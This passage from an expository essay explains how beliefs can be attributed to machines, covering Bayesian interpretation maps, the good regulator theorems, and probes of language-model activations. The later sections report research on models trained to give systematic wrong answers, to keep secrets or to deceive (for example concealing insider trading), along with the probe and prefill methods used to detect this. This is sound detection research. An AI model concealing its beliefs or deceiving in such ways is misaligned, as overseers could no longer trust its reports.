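All four satisfy the consistency condition exactly. Alice now has a complete description of the mechanism in Bob's head, but she still can't tell whether his prior is 0.3 or 0.5, just as she couldn't from his umbrellas. She can't even tell whether a higher number on the counter means that he expects rain.

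Virgo and colleagues state that a machine can have several different interpretations, and that no one can tell from its internal workings which is correct. Every machine has at least a trivial interpretation. They leave open whether something outside the machine could settle the question, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected it for.

Observing the weather doesn't settle it either. In this theory, an interpretation depends only on the machine's internal workings, because an agent can reason consistently from false assumptions. If someone secretly connected Bob's counter to a coin instead of the forecasts, the table above would stay the same, though his beliefs about rain would be worthless.

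Another limitation is that the condition requires exact Bayesian updating. If Bob sometimes forgets a forecast, rounds his credences or gives too much weight to the latest news, the reading that describes him best will generally fail the test. Virgo and colleagues suggest developing similar conditions for approximate reasoning, which a theory of real brains would need.

### Adding goals and actions

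Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the method to agents that act. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent can't see the true state of the world. At each step the agent acts, gets a reward that depends on the act and the hidden state, and receives some evidence about that state. The best strategy assigns an act to each possible set of credences.

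To interpret a machine as solving such a problem, one again assigns credences to its internal states, which must follow Bayes' theorem, now allowing for the effects of the machine's own acts. The machine's act in each state must also be the best one given the credences assigned to that state. The reward is part of the interpretation, and the machine never observes it.

Biehl and Virgo show that this is possible by constructing a machine from a decision problem published in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which can be interpreted as its credence that the world is in the first of two hidden states. The machine performs one act when the number is below 0.1188 and another when the number is above it.

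Suppose Bob takes an umbrella when his counter is at 0 or higher, but not when it is lower. This excludes the reading on which the forecasts are unrelated to the weather, because that reading gives him the same credence at −1 as at 0, so he would have no reason to act differently. If Alice assumes that he wants to avoid getting wet, it also excludes the reading on which the forecasts are usually wrong. But a prior of 0.3 with a threshold of 0.2 and a prior of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 both still fit. If she doesn't assume anything about what he wants, the reading on which the forecasts are usually wrong fits too, because he might want to get wet.

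McGregor and colleagues found a similar freedom in their framework, which used only inputs and outputs. Alice has more to check when she knows the internal mechanism, because the credences have to fit every change of state as well as every act. In this example, though, the extra checks don't remove the ambiguity she cares about.

### Does success require beliefs?

An agent that reliably succeeds may need beliefs about its surroundings. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. But their theorem covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex, and researchers in artificial life have since built many machines that do their tasks without any obvious model.

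Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that applies more widely. They describe an agent and its environment as two connected deterministic machines. An observer chooses which combinations of their states count as "good". The agent is a good regulator if there is a nonempty set of good combinations that the pair never leaves once it starts there. Whenever this holds, the observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about the environment and updating them from its senses. These beliefs are sets of possibilities, without probabilities.

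For example, suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. In normal operation, the heater is on only when the room is between 19 °C and 23 °C, and off only when it is between 21 °C and 25 °C. Whenever the heater is on, an observer can then describe the thermostat as believing that the room is between 19 °C and 23 °C.

The beliefs may be trivial. In a mild climate, the room might stay within range whatever the heater did, so the observer could assign the same belief to every state of the thermostat. This is how Virgo and colleagues explain machines that seem to succeed without a model. The beliefs also depend on which set of combinations the observer chooses, so two observers can attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat without either being wrong.

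*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects interpretation maps with an older idea in control theory, that a controller must contain a copy of the process it controls. These are different notions of a model, and it wasn't obvious they were related. The newer theorem requires fewer assumptions, and in particular doesn't assume that the agent can observe its whole environment.

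### Probing a language model

Alice can't yet read Bob's brain in much detail, but engineers can inspect every number inside a language model, a program trained to predict text. As the model processes a sentence, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. A probe is a small separate program for extracting information from these activations.

To build a probe for belief, a researcher typically collects statements that are known to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". The language model processes each one, and the researcher records the activations **a** at one layer. The simplest probe calculates

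probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **a** + *b*)))

where **w** is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The researcher adjusts **w** and *b* until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, then tests the probe on new statements. If it does well, the activations contain information about which statements are true.

That isn't enough to show that the probe has found a belief, for the same reason that Flint rejected mutual information. In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for calling an internal state of a language model a belief:

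- Accuracy: the state should track the truth, at least on subjects the model can be expected to know about.
- Coherence: the credences should fit together. For example, those for a statement and its negation should add up to 1.
- Uniformity: the same kind of state should represent belief on different subjects, so that a probe fitted to geography also works on chemistry.
- Use: the model should use the state in producing what it writes.

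A state can meet each standard to varying degrees. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier tested existing probes and found that some failed badly on statements with "not" added. Those probes had presumably learned to recognise something that correlated with truth in the training examples.

### When the answers are wrong

Probes would be most useful to Alice if they could find what a model "knows" when its answers don't show it. In 2023, Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose tested this by training models to answer correctly when a prompt named one character and to make systematic mistakes when it named another. They fitted probes on the first kind of prompt and tried them on the second. Their best method recovered 89% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in how well true could be told from false, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit the probe. The researchers had trained the models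 to make these mistakes, so the results may not carry over to mistakes that arise in other ways.

In a 2025 study of ordinary factual questions, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues defined a model's knowledge of a fact as how often a score ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. They compared scores based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words with scores from a probe trained to recognise correct answers. Across three models, the probe revealed 40% more knowledge on average. In some cases the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

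This is good evidence that the activations contain more information than the answers do. It is less clear whether the model believes the right answer. The information does well by the standard of accuracy but badly by the standard of use, since it has so little effect on what the model writes. The probe may also combine clues that the model never combines, much as a scientist might infer facts from the marks on a rock even though the rock has no knowledge of them.

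Other researchers have looked for signs of deception rather than for particular beliefs. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research fitted probes to a model told to be honest in some cases and deceptive in others. In 2025 they reported testing the probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses. Alice can use such a probe to detect a deceptive answer, but not to learn what the model believes instead.

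Behaviour sometimes reveals what a model knows better than its internal states do. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep secrets, such as a particular word, and compared ways of uncovering those secrets. In most of their 2025 tests, the most effective technique was to write the beginning of a reply for the model and let it continue. This relies on behaviour, but in a situation the model hadn't learned to guard against.

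### Where the labels come from

Somebody still has to choose the labels for a probe. Suppose Alice can scan Bob's brain every day, and she fits a probe using the actual weather as labels. If Bob has confused the icons in his app, his credence in rain is 0.10 whenever the forecast is "wet". It rains on 63% of those days, so the probe learns to output 0.63 for that state of his brain, which is the right probability of rain but not Bob's credence.

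She could instead use Bob's answers to "Do you expect rain?" as labels. The probe would then give the right result for the confused Bob, provided that he answers honestly, and that assumption is a response rule. To use the probe later, on days when he may be lying, she must also assume that the same brain state represents the same belief whether he is honest or not.

Using the truth as the label relies on the agent usually being right, while using the agent's answers relies on it usually reporting what it believes. Researchers try to choose easy statements on which both assumptions seem safe. But a probe that works on these could still fail on harder ones. In the problem of the diamond in the vault, for example, a reporter that tracks the diamond and one that tracks what people would think can agree on easy cases and differ on harder ones.

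Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels in 2022. Their method searches the activations for a quantity that behaves like a credence, in that its values for a statement and its negation add up to 1. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that many other features pass this test. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of each prompt, the method often detected which word had been added instead of whether the statement was true. As with Bob's counter, requiring coherence excludes some readings but leaves too many.

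Researchers can also change the activations directly. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a direction in the activations that separated true statements from false ones. By moving the activations along it, they could make a model treat false statements as true, or true ones as false. Such an experiment tests whether the model uses the state, which is much better evidence of belief than a probe's accuracy alone. But they could judge whether the model was treating a statement as true only by its output, and they had to assume what output a model with that belief would produce.

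An internal reading can still show Alice a belief that doesn't affect anything Bob does today. Suppose she has found that a certain brain state makes him take an umbrella, bet on rain and close the windows, and that he does none of these when she suppresses it. If she then sees that state while he is asleep, she has good reason to think that he still expects rain. She can recognise the belief from the brain state because she has seen how that state affects his behaviour when he is awake.
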